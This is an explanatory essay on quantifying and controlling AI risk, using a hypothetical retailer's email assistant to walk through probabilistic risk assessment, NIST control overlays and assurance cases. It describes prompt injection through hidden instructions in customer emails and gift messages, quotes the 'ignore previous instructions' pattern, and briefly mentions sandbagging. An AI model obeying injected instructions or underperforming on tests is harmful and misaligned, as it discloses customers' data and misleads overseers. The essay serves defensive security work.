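The rule of three holds only if the tests are independent and representative of the emails the assistant will receive. Testers can break independence by accident. If they produce 3,000 emails by rewording 30 originals, and the assistant treats all versions of an original alike, they have effectively run 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10%.

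Attackers break both conditions on purpose. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing. The sender learns from 100 failed attempts, which makes the 101st more dangerous, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent underestimates the chance of an eventual success. Suppose one of the retailer's attackers likewise finds a wording that always works and posts it on a forum. If the other senders copy it, the 5% estimate, which was fair for the old emails, no longer applies. All 10 hostile emails a day succeed, and the retailer discloses 3,650 addresses a year instead of 183.

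An attacker can also succeed by repeating the same attempt. If the 5% came purely from random variation between the model's replies, sending the same email 20 times would give them a 64% chance of at least one success.

Honest customers' behavior changes too. In December more of them write about gifts, and the assistant reads more gift messages written by strangers. A clean test in July would provide little evidence about how the assistant handles those messages. The count of clean tests also has to restart with each new version of the model.

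The developer has to consider capabilities that its testers may have missed. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a model may have a dangerous capability even if testers didn't find it, because they may have used the wrong prompts or tools. Touzet and colleagues add that estimates may become less reliable if models routinely perform worse in tests than they could, which researchers call sandbagging.

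### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Some steps have neither records nor tests. The retailer can measure how often its assistant obeys a hostile email, but not how many people will send one next year. PRA analysts fill such gaps by asking experts, using methods meant to limit bias. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their estimates. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the others.

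The experts may still disagree. Suppose three consultants expect 1, 10 and 70 hostile emails a day. If 5% of these emails would succeed without the filter, their estimates imply about 18, 183 and 1,280 disclosures a year. The average is about 490, which none of the consultants would defend. The board would learn more from all three figures, since it might accept 18 disclosures a year but shut down the assistant at 1,280.

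*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this kind of estimation to criminals who use AI, in six steps. The researchers choose representative attack scenarios and model each one as a series of events. They estimate the risk with little or no AI from threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then choose indicators of an AI system's capabilities, such as its score on a set of hacking exercises, and ask experts to estimate, as a range, how much a system with that score would help the attacker at each stage of the attack. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a value from each range and calculates the total harm, producing a distribution of possible losses.

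Nine cybersecurity experts took part in the Delphi study, a small group for so many judgements. One expert reviewed each estimate of risk without AI. The researchers also had language models act as experts, and a human expert checked their answers for implausible values.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that researchers found AI helped attackers across the types of attack they studied. In some scenarios it made more kinds of attack possible, while in others it let attackers work faster or let less skilled people carry out attacks. The workshop paper also cautions that different groups of human experts disagree on such questions, so their answers are an uncertain standard for judging a language model's. Language models can give coherent and plausible estimates of cyber risk, but nobody has yet shown that those estimates are accurate, and using them to estimate the danger of language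 models is somewhat circular.

### A version of PRA for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues explain why the nuclear method needs to be adapted for general-purpose AI systems. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, each with a known or modelled failure rate, but can't do the same with a neural network. An AI system may also reach its goals in ways its designers didn't expect. Assessors using the adapted version, a spreadsheet workbook, therefore make rough estimates for a wide range of dangers instead of precise ones for a few.

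The assessors first choose how detailed the assessment will be and record what the system is, where it will run and what safeguards it has. They then work through a list of the system's "aspects" in four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about, such as biology. Affordances are the tools and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access. Impact domains are the parts of the world that could be harmed.

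The assessors imagine each aspect at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wants, such as writing an excellent fraudulent email, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something people want, as with the retailer's invented returns policy. Wisakanto and colleagues think harms from competence are harder to predict and likely to be larger.

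Next, the assessors turn each danger into a chain of events. They can work forwards from the aspect, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. They rate the severity of the outcome on a six-level scale, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and its likelihood within a stated period on a nine-level scale. The top likelihood level runs from one in ten to certainty, and the bottom one covers anything rarer than one in a trillion.

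Assessors estimate the likelihood by multiplying conditional probabilities. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model can help with a certain crime at 30%, the chance that someone then misuses it at 10%, and the chance that the misuse does harm at 3%. The product is 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. The assessors record the band that contains this figure instead of the figure itself, so small errors often don't change what they record. But errors multiply along the chain. If each of the three estimates is three times too low, the product is 27 times too low, and a tenfold band that contains it will not contain the correct figure.

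The workbook then assigns each combination of severity and likelihood a risk level from 0 to 9. If team members' estimates differ widely, they compare their reasons and revise the estimates, and the workbook keeps the highest remaining estimate. A report card shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects, with a log of every scenario, the evidence and the assumptions.

Wisakanto and colleagues eventually return to a risk matrix, though one with much wider likelihood scales than NIST's. It suits rare catastrophes better than frequent small losses. At either 37 or 183 disclosures a year, at least one is almost certain, so the retailer would choose the top likelihood level in both cases. Because the report card shows the highest risk rather than a total, ten serious scenarios can look the same as one to anyone who doesn't also read the log.

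Experts from other high-risk fields reviewed the framework and particularly liked how it breaks scenarios into steps. Their reviews are evidence that people find it clear and useful, but not that its estimates are accurate. The paper describes an early version of the workbook that was in its first user tests, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough assessment takes considerable time and expertise.

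### Problems nobody has solved

An estimate covers only the scenarios that someone has modelled. The retailer's estimate of 37 disclosures a year includes only those caused by emails with hidden instructions. It leaves out disclosures that happen because the assistant confuses two customers with the same name, or because an administrator connects it to the wrong database. The experts in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggest that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds for this reason. A lower bound is useful for deciding what to fix first, but it is dangerous to treat it as proof that a risk is below a threshold.

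Most models also describe a single moment, with one likely attack and a defender who doesn't react. Analysts could add reactions over time, though each reaction adds more numbers to estimate, or they could keep the model simple and revise it often. The experts favoured revising a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, rather than only at fixed dates, but they doubted that the few people who do this work could keep up.

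If the evidence is poor, a model with 50 steps may be less reliable than one with five, because the longer model depends on more guesses. The experts didn't agree on how much detail is enough, or on which kind of diagram suits which risk.

Validating the estimates is the hardest problem. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes analysts most want to estimate haven't happened, and the point of estimating them is to prevent them. The workshop paper proposes partial checks, though none would show that the final probability is right. Researchers can vary each input to see which ones change the estimate, or run trials that test one step, such as how much an AI model helps novice hackers. They can also build several risk models on different assumptions and see where the results agree.

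### Are such numbers worth having?

Critics of PRA for AI can argue that numbers this uncertain do more harm than words. A director who hears "about 183 disclosures a year" may remember the 183 and forget that it rests on guesses. Touzet and colleagues support quantification but warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise-looking ones. Some of the workshop experts feared that detailed models would create a false sense of accuracy. Someone with a stake in the result could also adjust a few assumptions until the total fell below a threshold, and a reader might not notice.

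Defenders reply that people who refuse to estimate still make decisions, but on assumptions that are harder to find. If the analyst writes "10 hostile emails a day, of which 5% succeed", the retailer can search a month of email and count the hostile ones. If it finds 40 a day, it can correct that figure and leave the rest of the calculation alone. Wisakanto and colleagues make much the same case. They use broad bands partly to avoid false precision, and they don't claim their estimates are exact or perfectly reproducible.

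Numerical estimates can also help with a decision when they are wrong. If there are twice as many hostile emails as the retailer thought, its losses double with or without the filter, and a filter that fails independently of the model still prevents 80% of those losses. But if the filter and the model fail on the same emails, the filter prevents none. The retailer should therefore spend its next $1,000 on testing the filter and model together rather than on a better forecast of the number of attackers, a conclusion that would be hard to reach from a rating of High.

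The defenders have the better argument in the retailer's case, because the retailer will learn from its emails within weeks whether an estimate was badly wrong. Their argument is weaker for a developer that puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,100. Other people can usefully examine the developer's assumptions and test some of the steps, but a decade without a catastrophe would be almost as likely if the true chance were one in 200. The developer would therefore learn from experience very slowly, or too late, if its estimate was wrong.

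### Fixed rules alongside the estimates

Touzet and colleagues compared five industries and found that all of them combine probabilities with fixed requirements or tests, in different proportions.

| Industry | What people estimate | What they require or test without relying on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The yearly chance of core damage and of a radioactive release | The plant survives a set list of severe accidents |
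| Aviation | The likelihood and severity of each hazard | The aircraft can still climb if an engine fails at the worst point of take-off |
| Cybersecurity | Expected yearly losses in money | Scores for known software flaws reflect severity and largely set aside how likely an attack is |
| Finance | The loss that a bank should stay below on, say, 95% of days | Banks undergo stress tests that assume a severe recession or market fall |
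| Submarines | The risk from new technology, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries | The hull meets requirements that inspectors can verify |

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is the strictest of these. It certifies a submarine only on evidence verifiable by observation, measurement or testing. It doesn't accept PRA for certification, because nobody can verify the probabilities.

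Touzet and colleagues want AI regulators to combine the two approaches, with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes and probabilities for the rest. They recognise that such guarantees are difficult with current models, because no one can yet derive from a model's parameters what it will never do, as a naval engineer can calculate the pressure that a hull will withstand. They therefore call for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe.

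The retailer can protect its customers' addresses without waiting for that research. It could let the assistant open only the records of the customer it is answering, once ordinary code has confirmed who that customer is. If that code works, a hidden instruction can't extract anyone else's address from the database, whether the model follows 5% of such instructions or all of them. No similar rule would stop every false promise, so the retailer still needs to estimate how likely those are.

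## Choosing controls from a security catalogue

Restricting the assistant to the records of the customer it is answering is a long-established kind of security control. NIST's catalogue of such controls, SP 800-53, has more than 1,000 entries on subjects from passwords to fire protection. The retailer can't and shouldn't apply them all, so its staff need a way to choose. NIST's procedure for choosing works reasonably well for AI systems, and many of the controls the retailer needs are already in the catalogue. But no entry can guarantee that a model will ignore a stranger's instructions, so the retailer's most dependable controls are those that limit the damage when the model follows them.

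### Starting from a baseline

NIST sorts the controls into 20 families, such as access control (AC) and system and information integrity (SI). Each control has a requirement and a discussion, and many have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. Some also have enhancements, which add to the basic control and carry a number in brackets. SI-04(02), for example, is an enhancement of the control on system monitoring. (Federal agencies now also write "SI" for "super intelligence", which will confuse somebody.)

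A US agency starts with a baseline, which is a subset of the catalogue's controls. To choose one, it rates the damage that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would each do as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings determines which baseline the agency takes from a companion document, SP 800-53B. The moderate baseline has nearly 300 entries.

The retailer can use the same procedure, but choosing a baseline is awkward because the analyst who rated the impact of a leaked address High would need the high baseline, while the colleague who preferred Moderate would take the smaller, moderate one. Suppose the retailer takes the moderate baseline to save money and adds stronger controls for addresses.

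Its staff then tailor the baseline. They remove controls that don't apply, note which ones a supplier already provides, and fill in any values the controls leave blank. If they can't carry out a control, they can substitute another that gives comparable protection. They also add controls for risks that the baseline doesn't cover. The check on outgoing emails would be one of these, because output filtering (SI-15) isn't in the moderate baseline.

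An overlay does much of this work once for a whole class of systems, so that thousands of organisations with similar assistants don't have to repeat it. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, people who write an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance for a particular technology and set values for the blanks. Each organisation then makes any further adjustments its own system needs.

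### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST began consulting on a series of AI overlays in August 2025 with a concept paper. It first called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, then renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October 2026 to comply with the president's executive order on terminology.

The project covers five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. An agent here is a system that decides and acts with limited human supervision. The overlays are meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly means keeping information private, correct and accessible. An invented returns policy is hard to classify as a failure of any of these, because the real policy is still correct and available in the retailer's files.

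NIST (2026) set out a plan for five volumes in an annotated outline released in January.

| Planned volume | Subject | Use to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Explains how to use the other volumes |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Relevant if the retailer adds a model that scores refund claims for fraud |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Covers the assistant as a writer of replies |
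| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Mostly for the company that supplies the model |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and groups of agents | Covers the assistant as a payer of refunds |

The retailer's assistant both writes text and acts, so it would probably need volumes B and D together. NIST allows this kind of combination.

NIST has not kept to its timetable. It originally hoped to issue a public draft for one use case early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the first two volumes to the quarter ending in June. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible, expected the predictive draft in summer and the agent draft by early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). But the project page, updated on 20 October, still offered only the concept paper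 and the January outline. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027, if it has the resources.

The attack catalogue behind the overlays is changing too. NIST planned to match controls to the attacks in the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition, which is open for comment until 18 December. NIST says the draft focuses on attacks on agents, and it includes a new index of them. The draft should help with volume D, though NIST may have to rematch some controls.

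### One control from attack to adjustment

The January outline is the best guide so far to what an overlay will contain. NIST wrote it for two predictive systems, one that forecasts when equipment will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants. It has full entries for 11 controls and names 48 more as candidates, including input validation and automatic voltage controls.

NIST's method has three steps, illustrated here with least privilege (AC-06). This control requires an organisation to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access their tasks require.

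NIST first matches attacks to controls, linking least privilege, for example, to two entries in the 2025 attack catalogue. It then checks whether an organisation with the moderate baseline would already have each control. Five of the 11 controls, including least privilege, are in that baseline. NIST notes that an AI system may share the organisation's existing arrangements for managing access, and that least privilege applies continuously, from training to maintenance.

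The third step is tailoring, in which NIST leaves the requirement for least privilege unchanged and adds a discussion of what it means for predictive AI. Access rights should cover "users, services, models, and pipelines", where a pipeline is the series of programs that prepares data and trains a model. NIST suggests that organisations consider giving training pipelines, models in operation and monitoring agents their own identities instead of shared ones. It also wants them to limit each service account (the login a program uses) to specific data, model files and computers. It expects that people and programs will need different access at different stages of the model's life.

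The retailer could apply most of this to its assistant, even though the assistant is generative. It would give the assistant its own account for the order database, instead of one that clerks also use. The new account could read orders but not staff records, and the assistant could ask the payment software for a refund without having the retailer's bank password. The retailer would install new versions of the model from a separate account that the assistant can't use.

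But an assistant that answers 10,000 emails a day could need any customer's orders at some point, so an assessor could accept an account that reads the whole order table as "least privilege". A hidden instruction could still make the assistant use that account to extract a stranger's address. The assistant needs only one customer's orders for each email, so the useful restriction is tighter. NIST's wording allows this tighter reading, but the retailer has to think of it.

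Most of the other entries follow the same pattern. NIST doesn't change the requirement in any of the 11 and fills in a blank in only one, on scanning for vulnerabilities (RA-05). For that one, it says to scan when the system goes live, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. The added discussions can still be useful. Under impact analysis (CM-04), NIST warns that a minor configuration change could significantly alter what a model does. Without that warning, the retailer might let someone reword the assistant's instructions without repeating any tests.

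Pillitteri summed up NIST's advice to suppliers as "It's not a rip and replace", and the outline fits this. The outline may understate what is new about generative models, but NIST asked reviewers to point out gaps, including controls that SP 800-53 lacks. It also invited comments on its assumption that organisations already have the moderate baseline, which is a lot to assume of a small retailer.

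### SAFE-AI and the Defense Department's guide

Organisations that can't wait for NIST have two other attempts to use. Both date from 2025 and both build on NIST's existing publications.

MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, wrote the SAFE-AI report. It starts from ATLAS, MITRE's collection of attacks on AI systems, and connects threats to SP 800-53 controls. It also divides an AI system into its environment, platform, model and data, so that an assessor can ask which part a threat affects. The Defense Department's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide shows people who have to take an AI system through the department's approval process how to adapt the steps.

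SAFE-AI would be more useful to the retailer, which has a list of attacks and wants to know which controls address them. A defence contractor would need the department's guide more, because an official has to approve its system. Neither document replaces an overlay for assistants like the retailer's. Such an overlay would come with the controls selected and the blanks filled in.

### The Cyber AI Profile

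NIST is also writing a broader document, the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596). It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes, to AI. NIST calls the document a community profile and has written others for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The overlays cover only the first. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft has a table for each of the framework's six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). The tables give considerations specific to AI and assign each detailed outcome a priority from 1 to 3. So the retailer's security manager could use the profile to decide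 what to work on first, and an overlay to decide which controls to apply.

The profile is still a preliminary draft, dated 16 December 2025. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, and in May Pillitteri expected it to appear that summer. NIST's *News & Updates* page has no announcement of that draft, or of any overlay draft, between 5 May and 27 July.

The profile isn't binding, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat it as a benchmark for reasonable security. This is a law firm's prediction about a draft, though some of NIST's earlier voluntary guidance was treated this way.

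### Four design principles at the retailer

Staff can choose good controls and still put them in the wrong places. SP 800-160 (Ross et al.) lists 30 principles for designing a secure system. Some also appear in SP 800-53 as enhancements of a control on engineering principles (SA-08). NIST names three of these enhancements, including least privilege, as candidates for the predictive overlay. Four of the 30 principles would change the retailer's assistant considerably.

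**Least privilege.** The retailer already plans to restrict each lookup to the sender's own orders. Ordinary code will match the sender's email address to a customer account before the model sees anything, and attach that customer's number to every lookup. The model won't be able to change the number, so a request for a neighbour's orders will return nothing, whatever the email says.

The restriction depends on identifying the sender correctly, but anyone can forge the sender's address on an email. The code should therefore send replies only to the address on the customer's account, so that an impostor never receives the answer. The restriction also stops the thief who hid instructions in a scarf's gift message. The person who received the scarf didn't order it, so the assistant can't open the order or read the message.

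**Separation.** Ross and colleagues want engineers to separate the parts of a system that need different levels of protection. At the retailer, reading strangers' emails and paying out money should be different jobs. One model could read the email and fill in a short form with the order number and one of 12 types of complaint, such as "arrived broken". Ordinary code would check the form and decide on the refund by fixed rules. A second model, which never sees the email, would write the reply.

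A hidden instruction could still make the first model tick the wrong complaint. But a customer could get the same result by falsely claiming that his kettle arrived broken, so the injection gains him nothing. The code must also keep other text that customers wrote, such as gift messages, away from the second model. The drawback is that the second model receives only what is on the form. If a customer explains that she is returning a coat because her mother has died, the reply will be polite but won't acknowledge the death.

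The retailer should layer its defences by keeping its check on outgoing emails, because a programmer might make a mistake in the code that restricts lookups. It could also set an alarm for when the assistant requests far more records than usual. Layers add little if they fail on the same emails, which is a reason to back up a model with ordinary code before buying a second model.

**Safe failure.** When one part of a system fails, the failure shouldn't cause an unacceptable loss or set off another failure. Ross and colleagues call this protective failure. Suppose the order database stops responding for ten minutes. If the payment software treats the missing answer as "no earlier refund", it will pay some customers twice. It should instead withhold the refund and pass the email to an employee. Likewise, if the check on outgoing emails crashes, the emails should wait.

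A control that fails safely against one kind of loss can cause another. The $10,000 daily limit on unapproved refunds protects the retailer's money, but 50 false claims of $200 would use it up, and every honest customer after that would have to wait for an employee to approve their refund. Someone with a grudge could do this every morning. A smaller allowance for new customers would make the attack harder, though it would also delay refunds for some honest newcomers.

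### What each kind of control can guarantee

The restricted lookup and the refund limit constrain the system around the model. Other controls are meant to change what the model does. The developer can train it to resist attacks, the retailer can instruct it to ignore commands in emails, and a filter can keep suspicious emails from reaching it. The two kinds of control require different evidence and support different claims.

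| Control | What the retailer can claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup restricted to the sender's orders | Nothing the model writes can open another customer's record | A mistake in the code, or a wrongly identified sender |
| Refund limits in the payment software | Refunds without approval total at most $10,000 a day | A mistake in the code |
| Check on outgoing emails | No reply contains a stranger's address in a form that the code recognises | The address is in an unusual form |
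| Training against attacks | The model obeyed few of the attacks that testers tried | A new wording, or a new version of the model |
| Instructions to the model | The model obeyed fewer test attacks with the instructions than without | The same |
| A second model as a filter | The filter stopped 80% of test attacks | A wording that fools both models |

The first two claims cover every possible output, because the code never relies on the model's judgement. A programmer can read the code, and a tester can check it by requesting someone else's record or one more refund than allowed. The claims can still be false if the code has a mistake, but programmers know how to find and fix those.

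The last three claims are about test results. Better instructions might cut the share of hostile emails that the model obeys from 5% to 0.5%, but an attacker who sent 500 would still probably succeed at least once.

The check on outgoing emails falls between the two groups. It runs as ordinary code and always gives the same result for the same email, but someone had to list the forms an address can take and may have missed some.

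The retailer should work on the model as well as the code around it. A restricted lookup does not stop false promises, because they contain no secrets and move no money. Code can insert standard terms, but for everything else the retailer depends on the model usually being right and on people checking samples. It is sensible to use firm restrictions wherever the retailer can state exactly what must never happen, and to use training, instructions and filters to reduce the remaining mistakes.

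### Why no entry removes prompt injection

Several entries in SP 800-53 look as though they should stop prompt injection. SI-10 requires organisations to validate inputs, and SI-03(08) requires them to detect unauthorised commands. In the January outline, NIST adds that software should parse incoming data to check for system commands, much as it would for SQL injection.

The comparison works for the maintenance system in the outline. A temperature reading should be a number within a certain range, so software can reject anything else. The comparison would work much less well for a language model that reads email, because customers send emails to make requests, and the model receives those requests and the retailer's instructions as one text.

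One email says, "Please tell me the delivery address on my last order." Another says, "Please tell me the delivery address on Jane Smith's last order." Both are polite requests in ordinary English, and the second is harmless if Jane Smith sent it. A parser can't distinguish them by looking for commands, since both contain one. The difference depends on whether the sender has a right to the answer, which no filter can determine from the wording alone. The database can check that right if ordinary code has already identified the sender.

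Some attacks are easier to recognise, such as an email that tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions. Filters catch many of these and are worth having. But an attacker can word the instruction in countless ways, and the filter has to distinguish all of them from honest requests. If the retailer blocks every sentence that resembles an instruction, it will also block honest requests such as "please send the replacement to my work address".

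One control that NIST lists as a candidate for the predictive overlay, restricting inputs to trusted sources and approved formats (SI-10(05)), would come close to removing the problem. The retailer could close its email address and have customers choose from menus on a web page, which would leave no place for a hidden instruction. But customers couldn't express most of what they want to say, and a system that reads only menu choices hardly needs a generative model.

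So the catalogue gives the retailer good ways to limit what an injected instruction can do, but its controls only partly prevent the model from following one. NIST's overlay for generative AI, which is not yet published, may suggest better defences. But another filter wouldn't solve the underlying problem. No catalogue of safeguards can provide the probable solution, which is a model that reliably distinguishes its owner's instructions from other people's text.

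### What the controls cost

Every restriction so far would make the assistant less useful to somebody. The retailer can compare these losses by estimating how many emails employees would have to answer under each restriction. The figures in the table below are all invented, including the five minutes allowed for each email.

| Version of the assistant | Emails for employees each day | Employees' time | What a hidden instruction could still achieve |
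|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up any order | 500 | 42 hours | Disclosure of any customer's address |
| Looks up only the sender's orders | 800 | 67 hours | A wrong refund within the limits, or a misleading reply |
| Accepts only menu choices | 2,500 | 208 hours | Nothing |

The restricted lookup adds 300 emails a day from people who received gifts or wrote from an unfamiliar address. Handling them takes 25 hours a day, or about three full-time employees. The restriction prevents the disclosures that hidden instructions could cause, which the retailer's analyst had estimated at about 183 a year. Moving to menus would require roughly 18 employees beyond those three, mainly to prevent wrong refunds that the payment software already limits.

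Menus would probably fail Ross and colleagues' test of proportionate cost, so on these figures the retailer should restrict the lookup and keep the email address open. Menus could be worth the inconvenience for a clinic whose assistant handles test results.

The retailer should also count the controls that employees will work around. If approving a refund takes 12 clicks, a busy clerk may start approving without reading. Each further restriction then adds to the clerk's queue and may reduce the protection the clerk provides.

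### The complaint about checklists

Critics often complain that security catalogues reward paperwork. An organisation marks each control "implemented", an assessor collects the documents, and nobody asks whether an attack would succeed. The retailer's staff could easily do the same, writing "least privilege: implemented" beside an account that reads every order in the database, and they could still defend the entry.

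AI may make this worse, because an organisation can complete a form about a model it doesn't understand. If courts begin to treat the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark, companies will also have a legal incentive to record that they followed it, whether or not it helped. Many of the 11 entries in the outline are general advice, such as including AI components in existing processes, so a company could claim to have followed them after doing very little.

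Defenders of catalogues can reply that NIST never meant a catalogue to be a checklist. Staff who tailor a baseline properly must justify each control they add or remove, and NIST tells organisations to adopt as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as apply to them. This only partly answers the objection, because an organisation with that much discretion may adopt too few.

A better defence of lists is that they catch simple oversights. An engineer who has spent a month thinking about prompt injection may forget that a former employee still has a password, or that nobody logs what the assistant looks up. Those omissions can cause as much damage as an ingenious attack, and a list helps find them with little effort. Surgeons and pilots use checklists for much the same reason, and few people think the checklists replace their judgment.

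Both sides have a point, and nobody can yet test the argument on the AI overlays because NIST hasn't published them. In the meantime, the retailer can make its list harder to fill in thoughtlessly. Beside each control, staff could write the loss it should prevent and a test that would show it had failed. To test least privilege, the tester would log in with the assistant's account while it answers one customer and request another customer's order. If the order appears, the control isn't working, even if the form lists it as in place.

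## Judging whether the evidence justifies deployment

If a tester requests another customer's order and the database blocks the request, the retailer knows that one control worked once. But its director must decide whether the evidence about the whole assistant justifies letting it answer real customers. Engineers gather that evidence through verification and validation, and can set out what it supports in an assurance case. The retailer has much stronger evidence about the code around the model than about the model itself.

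### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its requirements. Validation means checking that such a system also does what its stakeholders need in the environment where they will use it.

Verification and validation can give different answers. The retailer's testers verified the $10,000 daily limit on unapproved refunds by requesting 51 refunds of $200 and checking that the software refused the last one. Suppose they then run last January's emails through a test copy of the assistant. So many people return Christmas presents that the limit runs out by ten each morning, and honest customers would have waited nine days for their money. The software meets the requirement, but the limit is too low for January.

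Ross and colleagues also want verifiers to report anomalies, meaning behaviour that they observe but nobody specified. In a payroll program, such behaviour is rare enough to investigate case by case. The assistant writes thousands of sentences a day that nobody specified, so its testers have to decide beforehand what counts as an anomaly, such as any reply that names a person other than the recipient.

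Ross and colleagues point out that an argument that only restates the requirements as claims relies on the assumption that those requirements are correct, cover enough and reflect what stakeholders want. Experience in aviation suggests that this assumption is dangerous. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification. They trace all the failures to the validation of requirements, and often to earlier steps such as finding hazards. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Its engineers hadn't dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

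Aircraft makers have this record because they verify slowly, expensively and well. Nobody can yet verify a language model to that standard, so an AI developer has both problems.

### Trust and the grounds for it

Ross and colleagues distinguish trust, a belief that something will meet expectations, from trustworthiness, which someone has to demonstrate with evidence. People often trust a system without any evidence because they have no alternative. Assurance is the grounds for justified confidence that a claim is true. Ross and colleagues describe three approaches to assurance, from weakest to strongest.

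Axiomatic assurance relies on assertion. The retailer has it if the developer says its model is safe for business use, or if an assessor confirms that the retailer complied with a standard. Compliance can inform a judgement, but Ross and colleagues say it can't be the only basis for one and call it a form of "veneer security".

Analytic assurance relies on tests and analysis. Tests can reveal errors but can't prove there are none. Synthetic assurance uses structured reasoning to combine many pieces of evidence into a conclusion about the whole system. It still depends on expert judgement, so it reduces uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

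Evidence can also count against a claim or be too weak to settle it. Ross and colleagues say that in either case, people shouldn't trust the system for that purpose without further action. If the retailer's testers have finished only half their tests by launch day, having found no problems so far doesn't justify launching.

### An assurance case for customer records

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. The retailer's top claim is that the assistant does not disclose one customer's records to another. The setting is the current code and model version, with customers who write by email.

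The retailer divides the claim into four sub-claims. The figures are again invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can open only the records of the account it is answering | Two programmers read all 200 lines of the lookup code. The database refused all 1,000 requests for other customers' orders | The assistant has no other route into the database |
| Replies go only to the email address on that account | The programmers read the code. Testers sent 200 emails with forged sender addresses, and every reply went to the real account holder | The account holder still controls that email address |
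| The model gets no customer records from anywhere else | Each email starts a new conversation, and the retailer has never trained the model on old emails | The developer keeps its promise not to train on them either |
| The model doesn't reveal other customers' details even if it receives them | On a test copy that could open any order, a newly improved model disclosed nothing in 5,000 test emails | Attackers will write emails like the testers', and the model won't change |

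Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of an argument to be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be too. The first three sub-claims meet this standard, because an assistant that never holds another customer's record and writes only to the account holder can't disclose one customer's record to another. The fourth sub-claim is a backup in case one of the others is false.

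### Why the restricted lookup counts for more

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between a measurement and the useful conclusion someone draws from it. Drawing that conclusion requires a theory that explains why it follows from the measurement. They also suggest weighing evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

The model passed all 5,000 tests, but it could still have a hidden weakness that an attacker who found it could use every day. If one in every 100,000 wordings that a tester might try made the model disclose whatever it holds, it would still pass all 5,000 tests about 95% of the time, because (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.95. A model without the weakness would always pass, so the clean result is only about 1.05 times as likely from a sound model as from a weak one, and it hardly helps the retailer tell them apart.

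Suppose a fault in the lookup code means the restriction doesn't cover accounts opened before 2015, which are 5% of the total. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen requests would all miss those accounts is far below one in a billion. But if the fault affected only one account in 100,000, the same 1,000 requests would miss it 99% of the time. Testing the code is therefore no better than testing the model when faults are very rare.

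Programmers can read the 200 lines of code and confirm that they treat every account alike, and they know how a database enforces access. But no one can tell from a model's numerical settings whether it treats every wording alike. Bloomfield and Rushby say that methods such as random testing and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, deliver "very low confidence" because AI evaluators lack theories for drawing useful conclusions from their measurements.

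They give a similar example from nuclear power. Some people fear that a civil reactor could explode like a bomb. An engineer can reply that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material. This is a much stronger argument than a calculation that a core with plenty of it would be very unlikely to reach a dangerous arrangement. The restricted lookup is like the engineer's reply, while the model's test results are like the calculation but have no physics to support them.

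### The strongest counter-argument

A defeater is a recorded doubt about any part of an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby require whoever writes the case to refute each defeater or list it as a residual risk. They suggest keeping refuted defeaters on file so later reviewers can see that someone has already considered them.

The most serious defeater here concerns the word "customer", because two people can share an account. Suppose a couple share one and separate because he is violent. She moves to a new flat and orders a lamp to be sent there, still using the old account. He writes from the account's email address and asks where the last order went. The lookup returns an order from that account, and the assistant's reply goes to the registered address and tells him where she lives.

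Every sub-claim in the table is true, yet this is the disclosure the retailer most wanted to prevent. More testing of the model wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the fault is in the requirement, which treats an account as a person.

The retailer can fix most of the problem by never putting a delivery address in a reply. The assistant would write "the address on your order", and a customer would have to log in to the website with a password to check it. That won't protect her if her former partner knows the password. He might still learn from an email that she had bought a lamp. The retailer can reduce these risks further by letting people split an account, but it will probably have to list some of them as residual risks.

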